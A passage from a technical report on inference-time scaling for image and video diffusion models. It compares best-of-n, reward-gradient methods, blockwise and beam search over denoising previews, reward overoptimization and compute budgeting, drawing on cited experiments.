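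A better substitute is sometimes available. Clark and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of JPEG compression and used it to train models to make images that were easy or hard to compress. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes training a differentiable surrogate to imitate the original reward. The surrogate adds its own errors, so a team should judge the results with the original reward.

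Goyal and colleagues estimated the gradient by making small random changes to the latent and measuring how the score responded. For a latent with 16,384 numbers, 100 random directions give an estimate whose correlation with the true gradient is only about 0.08, so most of each update is noise. Gradient-free search, such as the method in Ramesh and Mardani's *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (2025), needs only scores and doesn't estimate a gradient.

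*Flow-GRPO*'s main training reward and Bhatnagar's tests both used pass/fail checks of objects, so a gradient method would have needed a substitute reward. For such tasks, the relevant comparison is therefore between RL and best-of-n. If the reward is differentiable, like PickScore or HPSv2, the comparison should also include at least one gradient method.

### How gradients exploit the reward

Reward errors don't always hurt gradient methods more than best-of-n. In the linear example, independent reward noise of the kind Gao and colleagues considered would shrink the quality gain equally for both. Gradient methods become riskier when the reward model makes large errors on images unlike those the base model normally produces.

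Best-of-n rarely reaches such images, because it can multiply an image's probability by at most n. If the base model produces a certain kind of overrated image once in a billion samples, best-of-500 returns it at most once in two million requests. Gradient ascent doesn't have this limit and can move directly towards such an image. Clark and colleagues demonstrated this by training a model, on prompts such as "mouse", to make pictures that an image classifier would label "cat". The animals mostly kept their original shapes but gained cat-like textures, which were enough to mislead the classifier.

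With ordinary rewards, the signs are usually more obvious. Models trained with DRaFT on an aesthetic score eventually made very similar high-scoring images. A model trained on several preference rewards added rich detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Singh and colleagues found that objects named in the prompt, such as the Eiffel Tower, partly faded from the image under Universal Guidance.

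In Kang and colleagues' 2025 experiments, DRaFT and a related method, ReFL, reached high aesthetic scores, but prompt matching and diversity fell sharply. DDPO, which doesn't use the reward gradient, never reached similar aesthetic scores but also lost diversity quickly. Avoiding reward gradients therefore doesn't by itself prevent overoptimization. To detect it, a team can plot the training reward alongside ratings from a different scorer and the diversity of images for each prompt. If the reward rises while either of the others falls, people should inspect the images.

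Clark and colleagues tested several defences by training on HPSv2 and checking the images with PickScore. Multiplying the trained LoRA weights by a number below 1 worked better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty. However, their KL penalty covered only the last denoising step, so they did not test a penalty on all the steps. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the aesthetic scorer's units did not prevent the images from becoming alike. Rewarding differences between images increased diversity but lowered the aesthetic score.

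ReNO relies on a mixture of rewards, a limit on noise length and few updates. A mixture helps when the scorers make different errors, but CLIP-based scorers may share some errors. A team should therefore keep at least one judge out of the mixture, preferably one built on a different kind of network.

Guidance can also fail because early previews are inaccurate and their gradients can point in the wrong direction. A large difference between the rewards of an early preview and the finished image is a warning sign. Goyal and colleagues added gradients for the aesthetic score only after the first 40% of denoising. DRaFT avoids previews by scoring only finished images, and ReNO does so by using one-step generators.

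Kang and colleagues kept the preview gradient for training but gave early steps less weight and added a KL penalty. To make the previews more accurate, they used a consistency model, a network trained to predict the finished image in one step. Their method reached high rewards while losing less prompt matching and diversity than DRaFT or ReFL. They compared it only with other ways of training the generator, so the experiment doesn't show whether gradient training with these defences beats best-of-n when people judge the images.

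## Allow for scoring unfinished images instead of partial text

Best-of-n scores only finished samples, so it works the same way for text and images. Many of the gains that language models get from extra sampling, however, come from search methods that score unfinished answers, drop the weak ones early and use the saved compute on the rest. Similar methods can search during denoising, but they have to score a prediction of the finished image, which is poor in the early steps. Evidence that these methods work well for text therefore doesn't show that they will work for diffusion models.

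### What a partial answer offers

A token that a language model has written never changes. If a model working out 12 × 15 + 8 has written "12 × 15 = 170", every continuation will contain this mistake, so a program can discard the answer without generating the rest. If the line is "12 × 15 = 180", the program can try several continuations, and the network processes their shared prefix only once.

Beam search keeps w prefixes, extends each in c ways, and keeps the w best results. A process reward model supports this kind of search by scoring each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. Blockwise decoding, which Mudgal and colleagues developed for language models in 2024, draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the best one, and repeats from there.

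The ideal score for a prefix is its value, the average final reward over all the continuations the model could write. If 70% of them end in a correct answer and the reward is pass/fail, the value is 0.7. A prefix without mistakes can still lead to a wrong answer, so scorers for text also have to predict the final reward. According to Beirami and colleagues, Mudgal and colleagues used Q-learning, an RL technique for estimating future reward.

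### The preview and its bias

In a partly denoised image, nothing is final, because every step changes every number in the latent. Search methods therefore score a preview, which they compute from the network's own prediction. A diffusion model learns from latents mixed as follows:

noisy latent = √ᾱ × clean latent + √(1 − ᾱ) × noise

Here ᾱ is close to 0 at the start of denoising and reaches 1 at the end. The network predicts the noise, and solving for the clean latent gives the preview:

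preview = (noisy latent − √(1 − ᾱ) × predicted noise) / √ᾱ

For a flow model, the preview is a single Euler step that covers all the remaining time.

Dividing by √ᾱ magnifies errors in the predicted noise early on, when ᾱ is small. Suppose one number in the noisy latent is 0.80 and the network predicts a noise of 0.60. When ᾱ is 0.1, the preview is (0.80 − 0.949 × 0.60)/0.316, or 0.73. If the predicted noise is off by 0.10, the preview is off by 0.30. When ᾱ is 0.9, the same error shifts the preview by only 0.03.

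Even a perfect network would have this problem. Training minimizes squared error, so the best possible preview is the average of all the finished latents that could follow from the noisy one. A search needs the average reward of those finished images, but scoring the preview gives the reward of their average, which can be very different.

Suppose a search must choose between two noisy latents for the prompt "a cube beside a ball". Half of the finished images from the first latent have the cube to the left of the ball, and half have it to the right. All are correct, so the latent's value is 1. But its preview shows a faint cube on each side, and the scorer may give it 0.3. Every finished image from the second latent has the cube half hidden behind the ball and scores 0.6, as does its preview. A search that ranks latents by their previews would then keep the second and discard the better one.

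The bias can be upward or downward. Suppose a single number will end at −1 or +1 with equal probability, so its preview is 0. If the reward is the square of the number, finished samples score 1 and the preview scores 0, which is too low. If the reward is minus the square, finished samples score −1 and the preview scores 0, which is too high. Only a linear reward, such as the average brightness of the pixels, avoids this bias. A bias that is the same for all candidates is harmless. Blurry previews probably make smaller JPEG files than finished images do, but this doesn't affect a search for small files if the ranking stays the same.

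Singh and colleagues say the preview's reward is a tight approximation to the value when the network is perfectly trained. This is wrong for most rewards, because even a perfect network would produce the two faint cubes. They correctly expect the approximation to improve towards the end of denoising, because by then the possible finished images are nearly identical.

### Selecting during denoising

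*CoDe*, their search method, applies best-of-n to blocks of denoising steps. With 500 steps, blocks of 100 and n = 4, it works as follows:

1. From the current latent, run the sampler for 100 steps four times, with fresh noise each time.
2. Compute the preview of each of the four new latents and score it.
3. Keep the latent with the highest-scoring preview and discard the others.
4. Repeat until the last block, where the previews are the finished images.

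This takes 2,000 denoising steps, as many as best-of-4, but 20 scorings instead of 4. With a single block of 500 steps, the method is the same as ordinary best-of-n. With blocks of one step, it is the same as SVDD-PM, another published method, which selects after every step.

*CoDe* approximates the best possible step-by-step sampler for a reward with a KL penalty. That sampler multiplies the base model's probability for each next latent by e^(V/β), where V is the latent's value. *CoDe* replaces the value with the preview's reward, and the exponential weighting with best-of-n, which theory shows is close to it in win rate. Using best-of-n usually makes little difference, but using the preview's reward introduces the preview's bias.

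Blockwise selection requires a sampler that adds noise. With an ODE sampler, the four copies stay identical, so selecting among them has no effect. If all the copies get the same preview score at every block, the team is probably using an ODE sampler.

Feynman–Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps a whole population of candidates, called particles, instead of one winner. In a common form of this kind of method, the program stops at certain steps and gives each particle the weight

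e^((reward of current preview − reward of previous preview)/β)

It then draws a new population from the old one, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose β is 0.2 and, at the first check, four particles have preview rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, with no earlier rewards to subtract. Each of the four draws picks one of them, with probabilities 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% respectively. On average, the best particle gets 2.6 copies and the worst gets 0.1.

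If the last check scores the finished images, the intermediate rewards cancel and the weights along one particle's path multiply to e^(final reward/β), the factor in the tilted distribution. With enough particles, the method samples from that distribution even when the early previews are misleading, but a bad early score can permanently remove a promising particle when there are only four. *CoDe* does not correct for misleading previews in this way, however large n is.

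### What blockwise selection gained

Singh and colleagues compared *CoDe* with best-of-n and SVDD-PM on Stable Diffusion 1.5. All values in the table are relative to the base model. Higher values are better for the reward and the match to the prompt, and a lower FID means the images differ less from the base model's.

| Goal | Method | Reward or similarity | FID | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
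| Small JPEG file | Best-of-n | 1.23 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Small JPEG file | *CoDe* | 1.65 | 2.12 | 0.95 |
| Small JPEG file | SVDD-PM | 1.83 | 2.86 | 0.88 |
| Aesthetic score | Best-of-n | 1.10 | 1.98 | 0.99 |
| Aesthetic score | *CoDe* | 1.27 | 2.59 | 0.99 |
| Similarity to a reference picture | Best-of-n | 1.07 | 1.19 | 0.99 |
| Similarity to a reference picture | *CoDe* | 1.30 | 1.17 | 0.99 |
| Similarity to a reference picture | SVDD-PM | 1.24 | 1.42 | 0.98 |

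*CoDe* scored higher than best-of-n on all three goals. The result for reference pictures is the most convincing because the similarity measure differs from the reward that guided the search and *CoDe* moved no farther from the base model than best-of-n did. However, *CoDe* took about 1.8 times as long per image, so some of its lead may come from extra compute. None of these goals involves placing objects, which Bhatnagar found hardest for best-of-n. Style and file size may also be easier to judge from a blurry preview than an exact count or position.

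On the toy problem with two-dimensional data, *CoDe* with n from 2 to 10 reached about the same win rates and KL divergences as best-of-n with n from 30 to 500. When Singh and colleagues moved the reward's peak away from the data, the average reward of best-of-n fell sharply at both n = 10 and n = 50. The average reward of *CoDe* fell less with blocks of 80 steps (out of 1,000) than with blocks of 320. SVDD-PM kept a high reward at any distance, but its samples had a variance of about 0.0001, so it returned nearly the same point every time.

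A bound on the KL divergence helps to explain these results. Given the latent at the start of a block, *CoDe* makes an ordinary best-of-n choice among independent continuations, which adds at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. The chain rule adds up the blocks:

path KL ≤ number of blocks × (ln n − (n − 1)/n)

With five blocks and n = 4, the limit is 3.18 nats, almost exactly the limit for best-of-64, so *CoDe* can move as far from the base model as best-of-64 does, using the denoising steps of four images. Beirami and colleagues also extended their KL bound to blockwise decoding of text. They report that blockwise decoding generally achieves a similar balance of reward and KL with an n one tenth as large.

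With one-step blocks and 500 steps, the KL bound for n = 4 is 318 nats, which is large enough to allow the kind of collapse that SVDD-PM showed. The bound doesn't measure whether the added KL increases true reward, since blocks that select on misleading previews add as much to it as blocks that select on accurate ones. A plot of *CoDe* against best-of-n should use the bound for all the blocks, because the formula for a single choice among n would make *CoDe* look far too efficient.

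### Token-based image models

If previews are what limits search, token-based image generators might benefit more from search. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, tested this with Infinity, one such model with 2 billion parameters. Infinity makes an image in 13 rounds, from coarse to fine. Each round produces all the tokens for one resolution in a single pass of the network.

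Their beam search keeps three partial images and extends each in five ways in every round. Infinity then finishes all 15, a picker scores the finished images rather than the partial ones, and the search keeps the three partial images that led to the highest scores. Over 13 rounds, this makes 195 finished images.

They compared the results with those Ma and colleagues published in 2025 for FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter flow model. The scores are from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects and attributes. A vision-language model chose among Infinity's candidates.

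| Generator and method | Colour | Shape | Texture | Spatial | Counting | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, one image | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| FLUX.1-dev, search over 64 images | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Infinity, one image | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Infinity, best-of-195 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Infinity, beam search, 195 images | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

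With beam search, the small model beat the large one in every category. But it had already won five of the six with best-of-195, which doesn't rely on tokens, and beam search added at most 0.03 to any score. Infinity also had about three times as many images to choose from. The table is therefore good evidence that a small model with many samples can beat a larger one with fewer, but weak evidence that tokens make search work better.

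Beam search mattered more on DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts, where Riise and colleagues used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, both to pick images and to score them. A single Infinity image scored 0.94. Best-of-390 raised the score to 1.52, and beam search over 390 images raised it to 1.68. FLUX.1-dev scored 1.58 with best-of-96. On spatial prompts, the choice of picker had a larger effect than the choice of search method. With ImageReward as the picker, best-of-195 scored 0.27 and beam search scored 0.30. Switching to the vision-language model raised best-of-195 to 0.35.

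On GenEval's position prompts, beam search raised Infinity's score from 0.25 to 0.51. *Flow-GRPO* raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from about the same starting point to 0.99. The generators differ, and *Flow-GRPO* trained on GenEval's detector, but the gap suggests that search over tokens doesn't remove RL's advantage on layouts.

Riise and colleagues attribute Infinity's gains to its discrete tokens, which they say allow early pruning and the reuse of computation. Their main experiments vary the search method, the picker and the sampling temperature, but all use discrete models, so they can't isolate the effect of discreteness. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*, comparing two token models with the same training data, architecture and training compute. One generates tokens for a grid of image regions,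 starting at the top left. The other uses FlexTok, which turns an image into a sequence in which the first tokens describe the whole picture and later ones add detail.

Token order determines what a scorer can evaluate early on. For "a potted plant and a donut", the first FlexTok token narrows the picture to something like a plant, while the first grid tokens may show only a piece of wall. FlexTok is trained so that every prefix can be decoded into a complete image. Its decoder uses random noise to generate that image, so the scorer gets one plausible picture instead of a blurred average of many.

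Without search, the ordered and grid models had similar CLIP scores on prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Best-of-n improved both by similar amounts as n rose to 50. Beam search on partial images improved the ordered model rapidly but the grid model only slightly. Lookahead search, which finishes each candidate before scoring it, helped both about equally but took much more compute. The test used only 300 images, though Gao, Rezaei and colleagues found the same pattern on GenEval and with another pair of ordered and grid models.

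These results help to separate three possible causes of Infinity's gains:

- Discreteness is not enough, because grid tokens are discrete and beam search on partial images barely helped them. It isn't necessary either, since *CoDe* improved on best-of-n with continuous latents. No experiment here varies discreteness while keeping the order fixed, so its own effect is unknown.
- Order has the best evidence, because the matched models differed mainly in how their tokens describe the image. Infinity, which is coarse-to-fine but not organized by meaning, gained more from search than Janus, a grid model, and less than FlexTok.
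- Reuse saves a predictable amount of compute. In Infinity's beam search, finishing a candidate takes 13 passes in the first round, 12 in the second and one in the last, or 91 in total. With 15 candidates per round, that makes 1,365 passes, compared with 2,535 for 195 separate images. A diffusion program can save a partly denoised latent and branch from it in the same way, so this 46% saving doesn't depend on tokens.

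Best-of-n behaved similarly on both kinds of token, which is reassuring for anyone applying best-of-n results across generators. Differences appear only when the program scores unfinished outputs.

Ordered tokens make early scores so useful that Gao, Rezaei and colleagues generated images without a trained generator. They sampled tokens uniformly from the vocabulary and used the scorer to select among them, which produced correct images for 79% of single-object prompts and 32% of two-object prompts. With the trained generator, search raised accuracy on two-object prompts from 48% to 81%. Diffusion models also work from coarse to fine, but their early previews are averages of many possible final images.

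### When the outcome is decided

A weak early score matters because the important choices seem to come early in denoising. Bhatnagar tested this by switching models partway through sampling, using 33 prompts on which the *Flow-GRPO* model did much better than its base model. When the *Flow-GRPO* model made the first 8 of the 40 steps and the base model made the other 32, the images kept 89% of RL's gain in accuracy. In the reverse order, they kept only 30%. Half of the gain was in place after about 3.5 steps.

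The sampler spends many of its steps at high noise levels, so the latent is still 97% noise after 3.5 steps and 92% after 8. On these prompts, the first few steps therefore largely settled whether the image would be correct, when previews are least accurate. Most of the gain from classifier-free guidance came later, since switching it off after 8 steps kept only 36% of that gain.

Consistent with this, Bhatnagar also found that the scores of failed base images predicted no better than chance whether the RL model would produce a correct image from the same noise. If RL mainly repaired images that were almost right, failed images with high scores should have been more likely to become correct. The switching result comes from one RL-tuned model and from prompts chosen for their large gains, so it may not hold for a model trained on, say, an aesthetic reward.

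Ramesh and Mardani give more direct evidence that early scores are weak. Using an image classifier's score as the reward, they measured how much a preview's score changes when the noisy latent changes slightly. The score changed most at intermediate noise levels and much less at the start. Their search method tries both fresh random noises and small changes to the best noise so far. In the first steps, a fresh noise beat the small changes every time, so the search couldn't make small improvements based on early previews.

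In the same study, a beam search on previews used twice as many network evaluations as best-of-4 but did little better on two of the more demanding rewards. The classifier score was 0.554 for beam search and 0.546 for best-of-4, and on Stable Diffusion the CLIP scores were 0.2682 and 0.2673. A fair comparison would have used best-of-8, which might have beaten beam search. Ramesh and Mardani's own method reached a classifier score of 0.989, so previews can guide a search well if it tries enough candidates. But their method used 20 times as many evaluations as best-of-4, and the paper's main tables don't include best-of-80.

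As with text, a program can branch, score and prune while a diffusion model is denoising an image, and this can raise the reward at a given n. The difference is that the early scores may not be good enough to choose between layouts. RL avoids this difficulty because it needs scores only for finished images but still trains every denoising step, including the first few. This may be part of the reason RL did so well on position prompts, though no experiment has compared it with a search that scores its early steps accurately.

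### Testing previews before relying on them

Suppose a service can run 640 denoising steps per prompt, enough for best-of-16 with 40 steps per image. It could instead start 32 images, score their previews after 8 steps and finish only the best 12, which also takes 640 steps (32 × 8 + 12 × 32). If the preview scores perfectly predict the final scores, this is as good as best-of-32. If they have no predictive value, it is equivalent to best-of-12, which is worse than using the same steps for best-of-16 without pruning.

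To find out which is closer to the truth, a team can finish all 32 images for a sample of prompts, save each preview from step 8, and count how often the picker's favorite finished image was among its top 12 previews. If the previews were uninformative, this would happen 37.5% of the time (12/32). The team should also use a judge to count how often at least one correct image survives the pruning, because a picker that makes the same mistake on the preview and the finished image would otherwise look reliable. Images should be ranked within each prompt. Pooling all prompts can produce a strong correlation even when preview scores don't predict which of two images for the same prompt will score higher, because easy prompts score high at both stages and hard prompts score low.

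Bhatnagar tried a search over 32 early previews, using the same compute as best-of-16, and it gained only 1.8 points. Weak previews may not be the main reason, because finishing all 32 images gained just 1.5 points with the vision-language picker. Even perfect previews would probably have added little. When doubling n barely helps, a team should improve the picker before it tries to prune unfinished images.

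If the survival rate is close to chance, the simplest remedy is to score later. In the example, pruning after 16 steps leaves enough compute to finish only 5 of the 32 images, so the previews must be much better to justify the later pruning. The program can also finish each candidate before scoring it, as Riise and colleagues did. This removes the preview's bias, although one finished image is still a noisy estimate of a latent's value. It also takes far more compute. Ramesh and Mardani tested a thorough search of this kind, Monte Carlo tree search, which used 3,888 evaluations per image, enough for best-of-216.

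Nearly equal scores for all the early previews suggest that the scorer doesn't work on blurry images. A vision-language picker may answer "no" to all of them, which makes the pruning almost random. Shorter blocks mean more frequent selection, which gives the search more chances to exploit the scorer's errors. The blocks are too short if shortening them raises the reward but makes the images more alike or a worse match for their prompts, as with SVDD-PM.

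## Set the compute budget for images and video

A service with extra compute for each prompt can draw more samples, run more denoising steps, use a better picker or switch to a larger generator. In experiments on language models, the best choice depended on how hard the prompt was. For images, a poor picker can cancel the benefit of extra samples, and the ranking of search methods can depend on whether compute is measured in network passes or seconds. Each video sample takes far more compute, so n has to be small.

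### How difficulty changes the best use of samples

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested a Google language model, PaLM 2-S*, on 500 competition mathematics problems with up to 256 samples per problem. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them, then looked for the best method at each level.

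When both methods used a process reward model, beam search beat best-of-n with few samples but often fell behind as the budget grew. On the two easiest difficulty levels, beam search's accuracy dropped with more samples, apparently because it exploited the reward model's errors. For example, some of its answers ended in repetitive steps with little content. It consistently beat best-of-n on levels three and four, but no method helped much on the hardest level.

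They also fine-tuned the model to revise its earlier answers. On easy problems, using the whole budget for successive revisions worked best, since the first attempt was often close to right. On hard problems, a mix of fresh attempts and revisions worked best. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a selection step still had to choose an answer from the whole sequence.

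Snell and colleagues matched best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the samples by using the best method for each difficulty level. With search, 16 samples did nearly as well as 64 from best-of-n, and with revisions, 64 did better than 256. But they used 2,048 samples per problem to estimate its difficulty, eight times the largest budget they tested, and did not count that compute. A deployed system would save compute only if it could estimate difficulty with far less.

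The best-of-n in the search experiments also had an advantage that best-of-n for images lacks. It added up the scores of all samples with the same final answer and returned the answer with the highest total. If nine samples answer 188 with scores of 0.3 each and one answers 170 with a score of 0.9, 188 wins by 2.7 to 0.9. Images have no final answers to group by, so a single overrated image can win.

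Snell and colleagues then compared extra samples with a model about 14 times larger that gave one answer per problem. A larger model needs more compute for training and for every answer. Let M be the ratio of the two models' sizes, and let R be the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens. At equal total compute, the smaller model can use

M + 3 × (M − 1)/R

times its normal compute per answer. The 3 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and generation takes about two.

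| R | Samples per answer that the smaller model can afford (M = 14) |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

The smaller model generally did better on easy and medium problems or when R was low, and the larger one on hard problems or when R was high. RL training, like pretraining, is done only once, so heavy use favors it too. Heavy use favors RL more strongly than it favors a larger model, because an RL-tuned model needs no more compute per sample than its base model, while a model 14 times larger needs 14 times as much.

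*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported that the best strategy depends heavily on the language model and the process reward model, as well as on difficulty. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule such as "use beam search on hard prompts" may therefore fail even on another language model, so an image team needs to test it on its own generator and picker.

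The general idea of using less compute on easy prompts does carry over. The simplest version is rewind-and-repeat, which here means generating images until one passes a check. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 90% and the other half 10%. With a perfect picker, best-of-8 succeeds on 78% of prompts. Stopping at the first correct image, with a limit of 32 draws, succeeds on 98% and uses 5.4 draws per prompt on average.

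This method needs a checker that rarely accepts wrong images. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong images, only 36% of the images it accepts on the hard prompts will be correct. A team can detect this problem by having people label accepted images separately for prompts that passed on the first draw and prompts that took many draws.

Image models can also revise their outputs. In *Reflect-DiT* (2025), a text-to-image model refines its output using its earlier images and feedback on them. Bhatnagar cites evidence that step-by-step refinement with a vision-language critic beats independent sampling on spatial prompts, where best-of-n did worst against RL. A team with many spatial prompts should include refinement in its comparison.

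### More steps or more samples

Unlike language models, diffusion models can use extra compute to run more denoising steps on the same image. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, found that the gain from extra steps usually levels off after a few dozen, while searching over starting noises kept improving the images. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SANA 1.5*, saw no significant visual improvement beyond 20 steps, and objects misplaced early on stayed misplaced. This fits Bhatnagar's finding that the first few steps largely determine the layout.

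Candidates can use fewer steps than the final image. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Ma and colleagues used 250 function evaluations (passes of the generator's network) for the final image and varied the number for each candidate. Candidates made with few evaluations improved the result quickly, but it levelled off at a lower quality. Going above 50 evaluations per candidate brought little gain. With a total of 5,000 evaluations, a team could try 95 noises at 50 evaluations each and still make the final image at 250, compared with only 20 noises at 250 each.

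Ma and colleagues compared best-of-n with two local search methods. Zero-order search starts from one noise sample, tries others close to it and moves to the best. Search over paths adds noise to partly denoised images, denoises them again and keeps the most promising. Each method had 2,880 function evaluations on FLUX.1-dev for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts, enough for 96 images at 30 steps each. Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated the chosen images from 0 to 100. Without search, the rating was 84.29.

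| Picker | Best-of-96 | Zero-order search | Search over paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 86.04 | 85.90 | 85.86 |
| CLIPScore | 86.15 | 85.48 | 85.45 |
| ImageReward | 87.09 | 86.22 | 86.33 |
| Combined ranking of all three | 88.18 | 87.25 | 86.84 |

Best-of-96 came first with every picker, though by no more than 1.4 points. The local methods used only two neighbours or two starting noises, and might do better in another configuration. On ImageNet, best-of-n with a classifier as the picker made the images less varied, and local search reduced this problem.

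In another ImageNet result, Ma and colleagues found that search with true reward gradients used more compute than zero-order search but had no significant advantage over it. The compute savings from gradients seen with other rewards and generators may therefore not appear everywhere.

### How much the picker limits the gain

Picking the best of 64 images with the wrong picker can give a worse result than generating just one. Ma and colleagues tested this with FLUX.1-dev on T2I-CompBench. On textures, a single image scored 0.63, while best-of-64 scored 0.74 with ImageReward as the picker but only 0.58 with the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. On spatial prompts, a single image scored 0.24, while best-of-64 scored 0.32 with ImageReward and 0.26 with the aesthetic score.

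The best picker also depended on the task. Combining all three scorers worked best on DrawBench, where the judge rated overall quality. On T2I-CompBench, ImageReward alone beat the combination in every category, probably because the combination included the aesthetic score.

*SANA 1.5* raised its GenEval score from 0.81 to 0.96 with best-of-2048, using a picker trained for the task. Xie and colleagues first tried GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the models' ratings of single images varied between runs, and in comparisons they favored whichever image came first. The team then fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on 2 million examples. These used prompts in GenEval's style, excluding its test prompts, and images from another generator, FLUX.1-schnell. The picker compared images in pairs, tournament-style. An image that received a "yes" beat one that received a "no", and when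 the answers matched, the image with the higher confidence won.

That result is good evidence that SANA can draw almost everything in GenEval's prompts, but weaker evidence about how best-of-n would do on a service's own prompts, for which no such specialized picker may exist. Drawing 2,048 images takes about 2.2 hours per prompt at the 0.26 images per second that Xie and colleagues measured on one A100 GPU. They describe the improvement as roughly linear in the logarithm of n. If each of the 11 doublings from 1 to 2,048 images added the same amount, best-of-16 would score about 0.86.

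A separate picker takes up memory as well as time. One with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 GB just for its weights at the usual 16-bit precision. Choi, Kim and Kim (2025) therefore tested whether a generator could choose good noises by itself in *Performance Plateaus in Inference-Time Scaling for Text-to-Image Diffusion Without External Models*. They scored each noise with losses computed from the generator's attention maps, which indicate where each word of the prompt appears in the image. They used GPT-4o to judge the finished images.

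The benefit levelled off almost at once. On prompts that asked for two animals, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 52.6% with no extra method. With CONFORM, one of these methods, it scored 79.2% after 10 loss calculations and 78.5% after 300. The initial gain includes the effect of changes that such methods make during denoising, so it doesn't measure selection alone. The lack of improvement from 10 to 300 is the clearer result, and it suggests that the loss can't be used to separate good candidates from slightly better ones. But another method, InitNO, gained about three points on these prompts over the same range.

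A best-of-n curve can therefore plateau even when the generator is still producing good images. To find the cause, a team can have people look through all the candidates for a few dozen prompts. If they often find a correct image that the picker passed over, the budget should go toward improving the picker.

### Small generators with many samples

A smaller generator needs less compute per image, so it can draw more images on the same budget. Ma and colleagues compared PixArt-Σ (0.6 billion parameters) using the combined picker with FLUX.1-dev (12 billion) using no search.

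| Generator | Compute relative to one FLUX.1-dev image | ImageReward | Gemini rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | about 0.06 | 0.70 | 84.67 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | about 0.09 | 0.97 | 85.62 |
| PixArt-Σ with search | about 2.59 | 1.15 | 86.95 |

The small model equalled or beat the large one on both scores with less than a tenth of the compute, though Ma and colleagues describe the compute figures as approximate. The Gemini rating is the fairer measure because ImageReward helped to pick the images. On ImageNet, a mid-sized model with search beat a larger model without it at low budgets, but the smallest model was too weak for search to close the gap.

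The same study also tested search on a version of SDXL already tuned on human preferences with DPO. Tuning raised the average PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and best-of-32 from the tuned model raised it to 23.54, so extra samples still helped after preference training. PickScore was part of the picker, though, which inflates the 23.54 figure. The experiment has no best-of-32 result for the original SDXL, so it doesn't show how many of that model's images it takes to match one from the tuned model.

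### Which cost to count

Most papers on search in image generation measure compute in function evaluations. This unit doesn't depend on the hardware, but it leaves out the picker's compute and counts a pass through a small network the same as a pass through a large one. In Xie and colleagues' speed measurements, the smallest SANA model makes about 42 images in the time FLUX.1-dev makes one. A single image from the small model scores 0.64 on GenEval and one from FLUX.1-dev scores 0.67, so a comparison at equal function evaluations would hide most of the small model's advantage, which is its speed.

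Image counts can misrepresent compute even when the models share an architecture. Classifier-free guidance normally needs two network passes per step, one with the prompt and one without. Bhatnagar's DiffusionNFT model doesn't use guidance, so each of its images takes half as much compute as a base image. The 5.2 base images in its exchange rate therefore take as much compute as about 10 of its own images.

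*Flash-BoN* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) showed that the unit used to measure compute can reverse a ranking of methods. It compared best-of-n with breadth-first search, which scores previews of several partly denoised images and continues from the promising ones. With Wan2.1 1.3B as the generator, breadth-first search was slightly better at high numbers of function evaluations, but best-of-n did better when both methods had the same number of seconds.

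Suppose an image takes 2 seconds to generate and 0.5 seconds to score. In 60 seconds, best-of-n can generate and score 24 images. A search that scores each candidate ten times during denoising takes 7 seconds per candidate, so it finishes only 8. Measured in function evaluations, the two methods would appear to use the same compute per candidate.

The next table gives GenEval scores averaged over time budgets of up to 300 seconds per prompt. Depth-first search follows one candidate and backtracks when its preview scores badly. Flash-BoN generates quick drafts, picks the best one and finishes it at full quality.

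| Method | Wan2.1 1.3B | Wan2.1 14B | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-order search | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Depth-first search | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Breadth-first search | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Best-of-n | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Flash-BoN | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Best-of-n beat all three guided searches on every generator, both here and on two other benchmarks. Scoring time may not explain the whole gap. Guided search needs a noisy sampler, so for FLUX.1-dev the researchers converted the usual ODE sampler into an SDE, which can lower image quality. The scores are averages over the four images the picker ranked highest, so they don't exactly measure what a user who receives one image would see.

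The reversal depends on how long scoring takes. Bhatnagar's picker uses one question per image and takes only 0.04 seconds to score it, while generating an image takes 1.75 seconds. Scoring each candidate ten times would reduce the number of candidates in 60 seconds from 33 to about 27, ignoring the time to decode the previews. With a picker that fast, guided search loses little time to scoring, and its success depends mainly on whether the previews are informative.

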